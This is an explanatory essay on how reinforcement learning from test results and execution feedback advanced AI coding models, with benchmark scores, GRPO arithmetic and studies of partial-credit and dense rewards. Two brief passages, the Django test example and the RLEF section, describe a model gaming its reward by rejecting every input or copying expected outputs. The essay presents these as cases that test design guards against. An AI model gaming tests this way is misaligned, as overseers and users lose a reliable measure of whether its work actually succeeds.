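# Execution feedback and verifiable rewards as a driver of progress in AI coding

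## How coding models are trained and what has to be explained

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write computer code as well as prose. Unlike most prose, code can be run on a computer and the results recorded. Execution feedback is the information from compiling or running code, such as error messages, test results or running time. When training turns an automatic check of this kind into a score, without the judgment of a person or another model, that score is a verifiable reward.

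Training on verifiable rewards took off with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, according to Barber and Denain's article in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, which draws on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and the startups that sell them training tasks. OpenAI trained o1 on math and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Over the next two years, the best models went from fixing about a third of the software bugs in a standard benchmark to fixing nearly all of them. Much else about the models also changed, and researchers disagree about how much of the progress came from execution feedback.

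### A bug and its tests

A small repair to Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, shows what such a check looks like. Django's username validators are meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that they also accepted a username with an invisible line break at the end. The pattern for a permitted name ended in `$`, which most programmers read as "end of the text", but in Python `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text. The repair replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. It changes two lines of code, one in the validator for plain English letters and one in the validator for all alphabets.

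A unit test is a short program that checks whether a piece of code gives the expected result on a given input. For this bug, a test can give the validator a name with a line break at the end and check that it raises an error. That test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Django's developers had already written many tests for other features. One of them, in Debian's copy of *test_validators.py*, checks that Django refuses a password that matches the user's first name. Tests like that passed before the repair and must still pass after it. Without them, a model could pass the new test by making the validator reject every username.

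OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) labels the two groups FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS, and an edit counts as a solution only if it passes both. The Django bug is one of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The model receives the text of the bug report and the code from before the repair, but not the tests used to grade its edit.

To work on such a task, a model needs software that lets it open files and run commands. A model combined with this software is called a coding agent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple version, a loop in which the model takes one action and sees the output before taking the next. On the Django bug, an agent might search the code for the validator, run a two-line script to confirm that the bad username gets through, edit the pattern and run the script again. It does this in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that keeps faulty code from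 doing harm outside. Epoch AI also cuts the sandbox off from the internet and deletes the project's later history, because that history contains the human repair.

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a setting used to train a model. It usually consists of a sandbox with files and tools, and a grader that scores the result. For a bug fix, the grader runs the tests.

### What each training stage learns from

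A language model reads and writes tokens, chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the numbers inside the model, called weights. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey by researchers at Beihang University, Alibaba, ByteDance and many other institutions, covers coding models from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to their use as agents. Developers now often add another stage after pretraining.

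Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text and code, including public code repositories and question-and-answer sites for programmers. It picks up programming languages, common libraries and the good and bad habits of the people who wrote the material. This training teaches the model to produce the likely continuation, even when it is wrong. Since Grosse called the behaviour of `$` "a little known quirk", a model trained only on prediction would probably end a username pattern the way most programmers do and reproduce the bug.

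Mid-training continues next-token prediction on data that developers select for a purpose. For coding, this can mean commit histories, which record a project's successive edits, or transcripts of agents at work. A transcript shows the bug report, the search, the failed attempt and the edit in order, while a finished repository shows only the repaired code.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate chosen example solutions. People may write these, or developers may collect them from successful model runs. One good example is enough to train on. Barber and Denain's interviewees found SFT practical where good solutions are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

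Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers can use these outputs in mid-training or SFT, or distil after reinforcement learning, as the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K3 did. It first trained separate expert models for different domains and levels of effort, then distilled them into one model, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

In reinforcement learning, unlike all of these methods, the model produces its own training material. It attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A complete attempt, with its reasoning, tool calls and final answer, is called a rollout. When the score is a verifiable reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Nobody has to show the model how to repair the Django validator. Suppose it tries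 eight times, and three attempts block the line break without breaking the older tests. Training then shifts the model towards what it did in those three. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, the model learns nothing from the task because the scores don't differ.

In practice, later stages feed back into earlier ones. Barber and Denain found that developers also use successful rollouts as mid-training data, so some of what a later model learns by prediction comes from reinforcement learning on an earlier one. Cognition, which sells coding agents, built its model SWE-2 by applying reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, which had already been through a great deal of it. A "base model", meaning the model a given stage starts from, can therefore be very different from a raw pretrained model.

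### The record from 2024 to 2026

Three benchmarks cover most of the period. SWE-bench Verified measures how often a model can resolve real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, as judged by the two groups of tests. Most of its tasks are small. The developers who screened them for OpenAI estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a programmer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Terminal-Bench measures whether an agent can finish technical jobs by typing commands, such as configuring a network or analysing data. It launched in May 2025 with 80 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2025), so it has no scores from 2024. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary-school students that tests the ability to devise an algorithm for an unfamiliar problem and write it as a short program.

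Developers reported some of the scores below themselves. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the best results of the preceding half-year, R&D World (2026) collected Anthropic's later figures, and Terminal-Bench (2025) repeated the score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4. The 2024 and 2025 olympiad placings come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. The most recent scores come from two testing firms that ran the models themselves, in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) and *IOI* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*.

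| Benchmark | Date | System | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | about August 2025 | best reported | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | best reported | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | R&D World |
| Terminal-Bench, first version | May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 43.2% | Terminal-Bench |
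| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.6% | Vals AI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | late November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2% | Artificial Analysis |
| IOI | 2024 | OpenAI system | 49th percentile of contestants | The Decoder |
| IOI | 2025 | OpenAI system | 98th percentile of contestants | The Decoder |
| IOI problems of three years | October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra | 100% of points | Vals AI |

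Claude Mythos 5's score of 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified leaves only about 22 tasks unsolved, and the most recent gains are hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, after it found faulty tests and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. Its reviewers judged about 82 tasks to be extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written, so Claude Mythos 5 must have passed dozens of those. The earlier rise, from a third of the tasks to three quarters, is much too large for the faulty tests to explain, although exposure to the answers may have inflated it as well.

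Scores on different versions of Terminal-Bench are not directly comparable, because its makers keep replacing the tasks. Version 2.1 is close to solved. When version 3.0 came out in 2026, its makers reported that the best models scored about 34%. Version 4.0 followed in August with 66 tasks. The makers had repaired 19 tasks, raised the time limit to eight hours and dropped two tasks as "saturated", meaning that every model in the latest generation solved them five times out of five. Cognition reports that SWE-2 scores 92.8% on version 2.1 and 27.3% on version 4.0. Scores on version 4.0 have risen quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 37.3% for the company's previous model and 57.9% for the new one, and by late November the best score was almost ten points higher.

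The olympiad gives the cleanest evidence that the gains are more than recall of published answers. Vals AI included the 2026 problems in its tests, which came out after the models it tested had been trained, and Gemini 4 Argon earned full marks. The models had no internet access and received no score until they had finished. These results can't be compared directly with the 2024 and 2025 placings, which rank OpenAI's systems against human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reported that in 2025 OpenAI used general-purpose models and, unlike in previous years, trained none specially for the olympiad. In 2026 an OpenAI system also beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, with 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300.

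Models rank differently on contest problems than on practical work. Kimi K3.1 Pro, first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, came eleventh on the olympiad problems. The coding tests closest to professional work leave the most room for improvement. FrontierCode 2.0 grades a change to a real project on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. The best score reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* is 49.1%, achieved by Anthropic's own model.

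### The candidate causes

Several changes could have produced this record. Developers may have pretrained larger models or improved how they pretrain them. They may also have found better data for any stage of training. Cognition, for example, tripled the number of RL environments it used from one model to the next. Distillation can transfer a strong model's abilities to other models. Reinforcement learning on executed code is another possible cause, and the one that uses execution feedback directly. Models also reason for longer before they answer, and at AtCoder OpenAI's system needed about three hours to solve one problem.

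The remaining candidate explanation is better agent software, which can raise a score without any training. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection of the original tasks, depending on the software around it. Epoch AI upgraded its agent software, sandboxes and token limits in February 2026, and the scores of the models it retested rose significantly.

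A newly released model usually combines several of these changes, and its developer seldom says how much each one contributed. For example, OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work "across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without separating their effects.

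## How running code becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning turns test results into changes in a model's weights through a short loop, which developers repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

### One training step

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of the loop on programming puzzles. Each step starts with a draw of 64 problems. The model writes 16 programs for each problem, choosing tokens with enough randomness that the programs differ. The training software runs all 1,024 programs in a sandbox against the unit tests for their problems. A program that passes every test scores 1, and any other program scores 0. The software then compares each score with the other scores for the same problem and adjusts the model's weights once. The next step uses a new draw of problems and the updated model. Over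 the 768 steps of a full run, the model writes almost 800,000 programs.

The sandbox needs resource limits as well as isolation, because generated code may loop forever. In *RLEF*, a study from Meta, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) stopped a program if it ran for more than ten seconds on any one test or used more than a gigabyte of memory, unless the problem came with its own limits.

The goal of the whole procedure fits in one line:

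J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a task, y for a rollout and r(x, y) for the rollout's reward. E is the average over tasks and over the rollouts that a model with those weights produces. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, J is the model's average success rate.

Raising J is harder than improving next-token prediction. There is no correct next token to compare with, and a failed test gives no direct measure of how a small change in the weights would have altered the result. Policy-gradient methods get around this by working on the probabilities of whole rollouts:

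∇J(θ) = E[ A · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to rollout y on task x. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which a small change of the weights raises a quantity fastest, so ∇ log π(y | x) points towards weights that make this rollout more likely. A is the advantage, a measure of how much better the rollout scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every token in it gets the same advantage.

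The method still needs an estimate of what score to expect. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the model's other attempts at the same task as the standard of comparison. For a group of G rollouts, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

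where rᵢ is its reward, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group differ. Dropping the second network saves the memory for another copy of the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per task than the older methods, since the advantage depends entirely on how an attempt compares with its peers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.

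The full GRPO objective adds two brakes:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ( min( ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · Dᵢₜ ) ]

The sums run over the rollouts i in the group and the tokens t in each rollout, and |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. It starts at 1 and changes when a trainer makes several updates with the same rollouts. The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε typically around 0.2, so that no batch can change the model too much. Dᵢₜ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that is penalized. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Li and colleagues set it to zero, which removed the penalty, and made only one update per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1 and clipping had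 no effect.

### Two passes out of eight

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Django username bug and two pass all the tests. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add to zero. The rarer result always gets the stronger push, so if six attempts had passed, each pass would get +0.58 and each failure −1.73.

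Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how large the combined push is. When k of G attempts pass, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G. Adding up the eight weighted directions gives

update = σ · (average direction of the passes − average direction of the failures)

The standard deviation is therefore also the strength of the training signal from that task. It is 0.33 when one of eight attempts passes, 0.43 when two pass and 0.5 when four pass. It is zero when none or all of them pass.

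A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, which changes the strength of the update from σ to σ². A task with one pass in eight then gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split task, compared with 66% under GRPO. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to tasks the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, while Dr. GRPO directly maximizes the average success rate.

### Choosing tasks the model can sometimes solve

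If the model succeeds with probability p on each of n independent attempts, the chance of getting a useful group, with both passes and failures, is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

If a model solves a task 2% of the time and a trainer samples eight attempts, all eight fail about six times out of seven, and the trainer discards them. Sampling 64 attempts makes at least one success likely but takes eight times as much computation. Sampling more attempts doesn't help if the success rate is exactly zero.

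Real task collections contain many problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 math problems that a small Llama model had attempted 64 times each. On average, 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would give none with groups of 64. The share can be larger in coding. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 60 to 70% of groups gave no signal when they trained a model on programming problems with an all-or-nothing reward.

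Trainers can respond by sampling more attempts on hard tasks. Bay and Yearick calculated that a task with a 50% success rate needs 11 attempts to get 95% of the signal from a very large group, while one with a 5% success rate needs 69. A fixed group size therefore gives too many attempts to tasks of medium difficulty and too few to hard ones. Another method, DAPO, discards groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail and draws replacements until the batch is full. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial tasks, Bay and Yearick found that DAPO learned the hardest quarter fastest but sampled 3.5 times as much. Their simulated "model" had a single adjustable number per task, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but leaves out how learning one task helps or harms another.

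Trainers can also filter the tasks in advance, keeping those that the current model solves some of the time. This selection goes out of date as the model improves, because tasks it solves nearly every time stop contributing to training. A developer who wants to keep training therefore needs a supply of harder tasks with reliable tests, which gives firms such as Cognition a reason to keep building new RL environments.

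### How much information a test result carries

The basic pass/fail reward is a sparse training signal, although people often call execution feedback dense. The model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and code before it receives a single number, which has only two possible values.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the gap in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, every token is a correct answer for the model to learn from. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes at most about 16 bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. Most tokens are easy to guess from context, so Ord put the real figure at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he divided the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights by the estimated number of tokens in its training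 data and also got about 3 bits.

A pass/fail reward supplies at most one bit per rollout. Judging by published figures for DeepSeek-R1, Ord assumed more than 10,000 tokens per rollout for reasoning models of the o1 generation. For long agent tasks, Ord assumed about a million. The reward therefore supplies less than one ten-thousandth of a bit per token for the reasoning models and less than one millionth for the agent tasks. Ord concluded that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from in an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

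A pass/fail result carries at most one bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely beforehand. On a task with a 2% success rate, the average attempt yields about 0.14 bits, because failure is nearly certain. Tasks the model solves about half the time therefore give the most information per attempt, and they are also the best tasks according to the GRPO arithmetic.

Several of Ord's inputs are guesses, since the leading labs don't publish the length of their training rollouts. The figures are also upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less in either kind of training. Ord adds that some bits are more useful than others. Much of pretraining is predicting details like the exact wording of a hasty online comment, while a test result bears directly on the task.

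This last caveat matters most for judging reinforcement learning on code. A pretrained model can already write a parser or search a repository, and may only need to learn which of its existing behaviors to use. Choosing one behavior out of a thousand takes about ten bits. A sparse signal can supply that much information, though it could never have taught the model Python. Ord similarly explains that such training succeeds because it can teach a narrow skill in great depth, while pretraining supplies the breadth.

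The signal is not only scarce but also coarse, because GRPO gives every token in a failed program the same negative advantage, even in lines that were right. Comparing programs within a group partly corrects this. If passing and failing programs share the same opening lines, the positive and negative updates to those lines largely cancel. But the correction is imprecise when programs are long and passes are rare.

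Running a program produces much more than a verdict, however, and researchers have tried several ways to put the extra information to use.

### Partial credit for passing some of the tests

The obvious improvement is to reward a program for the share of tests it passes. A program that passes 15 of 20 tests then scores 0.75 instead of 0, and a group in which no program passes every test can still contribute to training.

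Li and colleagues compared this partial-credit reward with the all-or-nothing version on three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO on all three and a second algorithm, RLOO, on one. They trained on 3,521 puzzles and tested on 403 others, measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the main run, partial credit sped up early training, but the advantage faded, and the final pass@1 was 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% without it. On another model, pass@1 was 44.2% with partial credit and 46.4% with the all-or-nothing reward. The other two comparisons were nearly tied on pass@1. Pass@16 was higher with the all-or-nothing reward in all four comparisons, by about two points.

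The partial scores were more varied, with at least three different scores in 77.5% of the groups that gave any signal. But they did little to push the model toward correct solutions. Li and colleagues took 392 tasks on which none of the model's 16 attempts passed everything, obtained a correct solution to each from a stronger model, and found that one update with partial credit made that solution barely more likely on average.

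One of their cases shows why. The task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers together and divided the product by each number in turn. The product becomes so large that the program is too slow on large grids, but it passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another attempt used a suitable method but made a logical error and passed fewer tests. Partial credit therefore pushed the model towards the method that was too slow to succeed and away from the program that needed only a small repair. A language model that Li and colleagues used to classify the errors found this kind of conflict in 225 of the 392 tasks (57.4%). That share depends on the classifying model's judgment, but the direct measurement of the updates supports the same conclusion.

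Wang and colleagues blamed a different feature of test suites, the sheer number of easy tests. When they ran the model Qwen3-8B on a standard collection of problems, more than 90% of the tests were already easy for it on over half of the problems. Counting passed tests therefore mostly measures success on easy cases. Their method, VeRPO, gives each test the weight

w = exp(−αρ) / (N(ρ) + δ)

where ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, α (set to 2) controls how much hard tests count, N(ρ) is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a problem has 18 tests that 90% of the programs pass and two that 10% pass. Under the plain share-of-tests reward, the easy tests are worth 90% of the points. Under VeRPO they are worth about 17%. VeRPO also keeps a separate reward for passing the whole suite.

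With VeRPO, the share of groups that gave no signal fell below 25%. In training that allowed up to four attempts per problem, VeRPO beat GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward by about 3.1 points on average. The largest gain was on a set of Codeforces contest problems, where the score rose from 31.6% to 40.4%. When Wang and colleagues removed the partial credit and kept their other changes, the Codeforces score was 34.7%, so partial credit accounts for roughly six of the nine points. In single-attempt training, the average gain was only 1.3 points. VeRPO's extra calculation took less than 0.02% of the training time.

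In both studies, the raw share of passed tests was an unreliable reward. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it did a little better than the all-or-nothing reward on some benchmarks and a little worse on others. The results differ on whether weighting fixes the problem. Li and colleagues also gave harder tests more weight, and it didn't help. But they sorted the tests into three fixed levels of difficulty, while VeRPO recalculates difficulty from the model's current attempts and corrects for the number of similar tests. The correction for similar tests seems to be the important part. Without it, VeRPO's score on Codeforces fell to 35.1%, slightly below the 35.8% it reached with raw pass rates. Since the studies used different problems and training settings, another group needs to reproduce VeRPO's gains before they can count as a general result.

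### Locating the faulty line

Another approach keeps the test result but changes which tokens it penalizes. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) starts from a correct reference program for each problem. When an attempt runs but fails a test, the method runs the attempt and the reference on the same input and records the values of their variables along the way. A second language model, the debugger, finds the first point where the two runs diverge, and only the tokens at that point receive the negative advantage. For a syntax error, the method uses the location that the Python interpreter reports.

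On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the method scored 82.1%, compared with 79.0% for ordinary GRPO. On MBPP, another set of basic problems, it scored 68.9% against 67.4%. Training took 18% longer. The HumanEval gain is about five problems, and better placement of blame may not explain all of it. The method also adds hints to the prompt, which the debugger derives from the reference solution, and the competing methods had no such hints. With a weaker debugger of 1.5 billion parameters, the method scored 78.9% and 66.1%, slightly below ordinary GRPO, so the useful information came partly from another model's judgment of the execution record.

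Some errors are easy to locate without such help. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) used a grammar checker and a linter, a program that looks for suspicious code without running it, to penalize particular tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP. However, they had no way to trace a failed unit test to particular tokens, so they spread that part of the reward evenly over the code. They also didn't train a comparison model with the same rewards given only at the end, so the result shows that the whole method works but not how much the dense rewards contributed.

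### Feeding error messages back

Execution feedback can also enter training as text the model reads. In Gehring and colleagues' method, RLEF, the model writes a program for a contest problem, and the software runs it on a few public tests, which usually appear in the problem statement. If a test fails, the model receives either the input, the expected output and the actual output, or an error message, and tries again, with up to three attempts in total. The reward then depends on a larger set of private tests: +1 if the final program passes every test and −1 if it does not. Any response without valid code also incurs a penalty of 0.2. Keeping the private tests hidden stops the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the error messages.

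In one example, the task is to find the largest remainder when dividing one whole number by another, with both numbers in a given range. The model's first program printed 13 instead of 12 for the range 8 to 26. After being told of the mismatch, the model wrote a correct program that tried every divisor, but it was too slow for ranges up to a billion. After receiving a time-out message, the model found a formula that gives the answer at once.

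Without this training, models made poor use of such messages. Llama 3.1 8B solved 11.8% of the test problems with three independent attempts and 10.5% with three attempts that included feedback. GPT-4o also did slightly worse with feedback. The untrained Llama models often repeated the same program. After RLEF, the 8B model solved 16.0% with feedback, and the 70B model rose from 27.5% to 40.1%.

Further experiments separated the effect of the messages from that of reinforcement learning in general:

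- Training the 70B model on single attempts, without messages, brought it to 32.9% when it later received feedback, less than half of the full gain.
- Withholding the messages while training the 8B model on three attempts left it at 10.9%.
- Supervised fine-tuning on more than 300,000 successful rollouts produced no improvement on the test problems.
- When the trained models received error messages from an unrelated problem, they repaired far fewer of their mistakes.

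The last result is good evidence that the models had learned to use the messages and were not just making more varied guesses. But the gain was smaller with a larger budget. With 100 programs generated per problem and ten allowed submissions, the 70B model improved only from 50.3% to 54.5%.

RLEF's reward is as sparse as any pass/fail reward, and Ord's ceiling of one bit per rollout applies almost unchanged. The model receives the detailed execution feedback during the rollout and can act on it immediately. The reward then reinforces whatever use of that feedback led to a working program.

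### From single programs to whole repositories

Reinforcement learning from unit tests is older than the reasoning models that made it prominent. *CodeRL* (2022) treated program writing as a reinforcement learning problem. Its return depended on unit tests, and a second network, the critic, predicted errors to provide feedback along the way. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, CodeRL's reward distinguished several kinds of failure. In 2023, PPO-Coder added a reward for structural similarity to a reference solution, and RLTF used more detailed feedback from the tests. In 2024, StepCoder updated the model using only code that had run.

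These projects added components to compensate for sparse rewards, but later work made progress with simpler methods. Gehring and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues achieved substantial gains on contest problems with a stronger code model and a simple pass/fail reward. GRPO then removed the critic, and DeepSeek-R1 popularized this simpler approach in 2025. The arithmetic of mixed groups suggests one reason why simpler methods began to work. A weak model almost never passes all the tests on a hard problem, so it needs feedback on partial success. A better pretrained model already produces some complete solutions, which a pass/fail reward can reinforce.

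Training then expanded from contest problems to repository tasks. In a contest problem, the model writes one short program from a complete description, and running the tests takes little compute. A repository task such as the Django bug may require finding the relevant file among thousands. Projects such as SWE-Gym and DeepSWE train agents on repository tasks, using each repository's own tests as the reward.

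This changes every part of the training step. A task now needs a sandbox with the right version of the project and its dependencies. A rollout becomes a long series of commands and outputs, and the agent decides what to run. It receives execution feedback throughout, as in RLEF, but may have to write its own test to get useful feedback. The final check can mean running a large test suite for every rollout in the group. Masud and colleagues class repository repair as a task with an "expensive oracle", and found that this has led some developers to supplement or replace test results with signals that are easier to compute. SWE-RL, for example, rewards similarity to the human repair and runs no code.

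Longer rollouts also make the reward sparser. One verdict covers dozens of decisions, including which files to open and when to stop, and a single bad edit can spoil an otherwise sound repair. Better credit assignment would help more here than on short puzzles, but the methods for it were developed on those puzzles. Wang and colleagues tested VeRPO only on standalone problems. Kumar and colleagues' method needs a reference program whose structure resembles the attempt, and they leave longer programs and changes across several files to future work.

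## Three views of why coding advanced so fast

Coding scores rose steeply once labs began to train on pass/fail results, even though each result carries very little information. Researchers and programmers explain the rise in three ways. The checkability view is that coding advanced fast mainly because a computer can check code. The elicitation view is that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that came from pretraining, better data and stronger teacher models. The measurement view is that progress is fastest on the part of software work that tests measure, so scores overstate overall progress.

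The checkability and elicitation views are rival explanations of the record. The measurement view concerns how much progress there is to explain, so it is compatible with either. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, has argued for parts of all three.

### Checkability as the main cause

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability here has five conditions:

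1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

When these conditions hold, Wei argues, a trainer can update the model many times, with a lot of signal in each update.

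Karpathy gave a shorter list in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Karpathy asks how far an AI can "practice" a task. The task must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each attempt.

Code meets most of Wei's conditions, but competition mathematics meets some of them better:

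| Condition | Code with tests | Competition mathematics | Essay writing | Laboratory science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | mostly | yes | no | mostly |
| Fast to verify | usually | yes | partly | no |
| Scalable to verify | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Low noise | partly | mostly | no | partly |
| Continuous reward | partly | no | partly | often |

**Objective truth.** A competition problem usually has one correct final answer. Programmers agree that Django's username validator should reject a line break, though they may disagree about whether a fix is well written. Readers disagree much more about what makes an essay good. Experiments can settle many scientific questions, but a trainer can't simply copy the answers from journals. Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that published results often conflict even on basic questions. They write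 for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the AI industry.

**Speed.** A mathematical answer can be checked immediately against an answer key. Tests for a short program take seconds, while a large project's test suite can take much longer. Wei notes that checking the facts in an essay may take longer than writing it. Many biology experiments take days. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, Wei's extreme example, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years.

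**Scale.** A trainer can copy a sandbox as often as the hardware allows, and Kourabi and Patel report that some labs can run more than 10,000 at once. Experiments need materials, equipment and laboratory space. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of a single biological experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times, with grading, for a trivial sum. A sandbox also meets Karpathy's "resettable" condition because it returns to exactly the same state, which a living sample doesn't. For essays, human readers are slow and expensive. LLM judges, which are language models that score another model's output, are fast and cheap but may misjudge quality.

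**Noise.** A correct final answer in mathematics usually means a correct solution, but a model can reach it through luck or a faulty argument. Tests cover only some possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass. Laboratory measurements contain errors, and repeating the experiment to reduce them costs more money. Essay grades depend heavily on the grader. Karpathy still thinks almost any task can become verifiable to some extent. In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he suggested that a council of LLM judges could probably produce reasonable results for writing.

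**Continuous reward** is the weakest point for both code and competition mathematics, where an answer is usually right or wrong. The share of tests passed ranks programs, but Li and colleagues found that it can favor a method that will never work. Running time is a better scale when the goal is speed. Experiments often produce a quantity, such as the strength of a material, and readers can rank essays, though they won't all agree on the order. Wei's model case is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, a problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on. Valid answers are easy to rank by the size of the outer hexagon.

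Willison's yearly review, *2025* (2025), describes a second advantage of code: a coding agent gets execution feedback while people are using it. Willison thinks the greatest benefit of reasoning models was their ability to plan and adjust this kind of work with tools. A model writing an essay gets no similar signal when a paragraph fails.

Karpathy (2025) makes the historical part of the case in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. Earlier forms of SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback were short stages. RLVR allowed much longer training, and it gave so much improvement for the money that labs moved computation to it from pretraining. Karpathy concluded that most of the year's progress came from labs using up the untapped potential of this new stage, with models of similar size and much longer RL runs. Patel and Kourabi (2025) put it more bluntly in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, calling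 reinforcement learning "the reason" for better and cheaper results on tests such as SWE-bench.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning can improve a model at any task that it can attempt many times and that has an automatic score closely tied to success.
2. Tests supply such scores for much of programming, while most professional work has nothing comparable.
3. Imitation can't replace this training, because nobody knows which steps of reasoning, or which ways of recovering from a mistake, work best for a language model. The model has to find them by trial.
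4. From late 2024, labs made their RL runs much longer while the size of their models changed little.
5. Models improved most in mathematics, code and neighboring fields, and remained unreliable elsewhere.

Conclusion: checkability is the main reason why coding advanced so fast.

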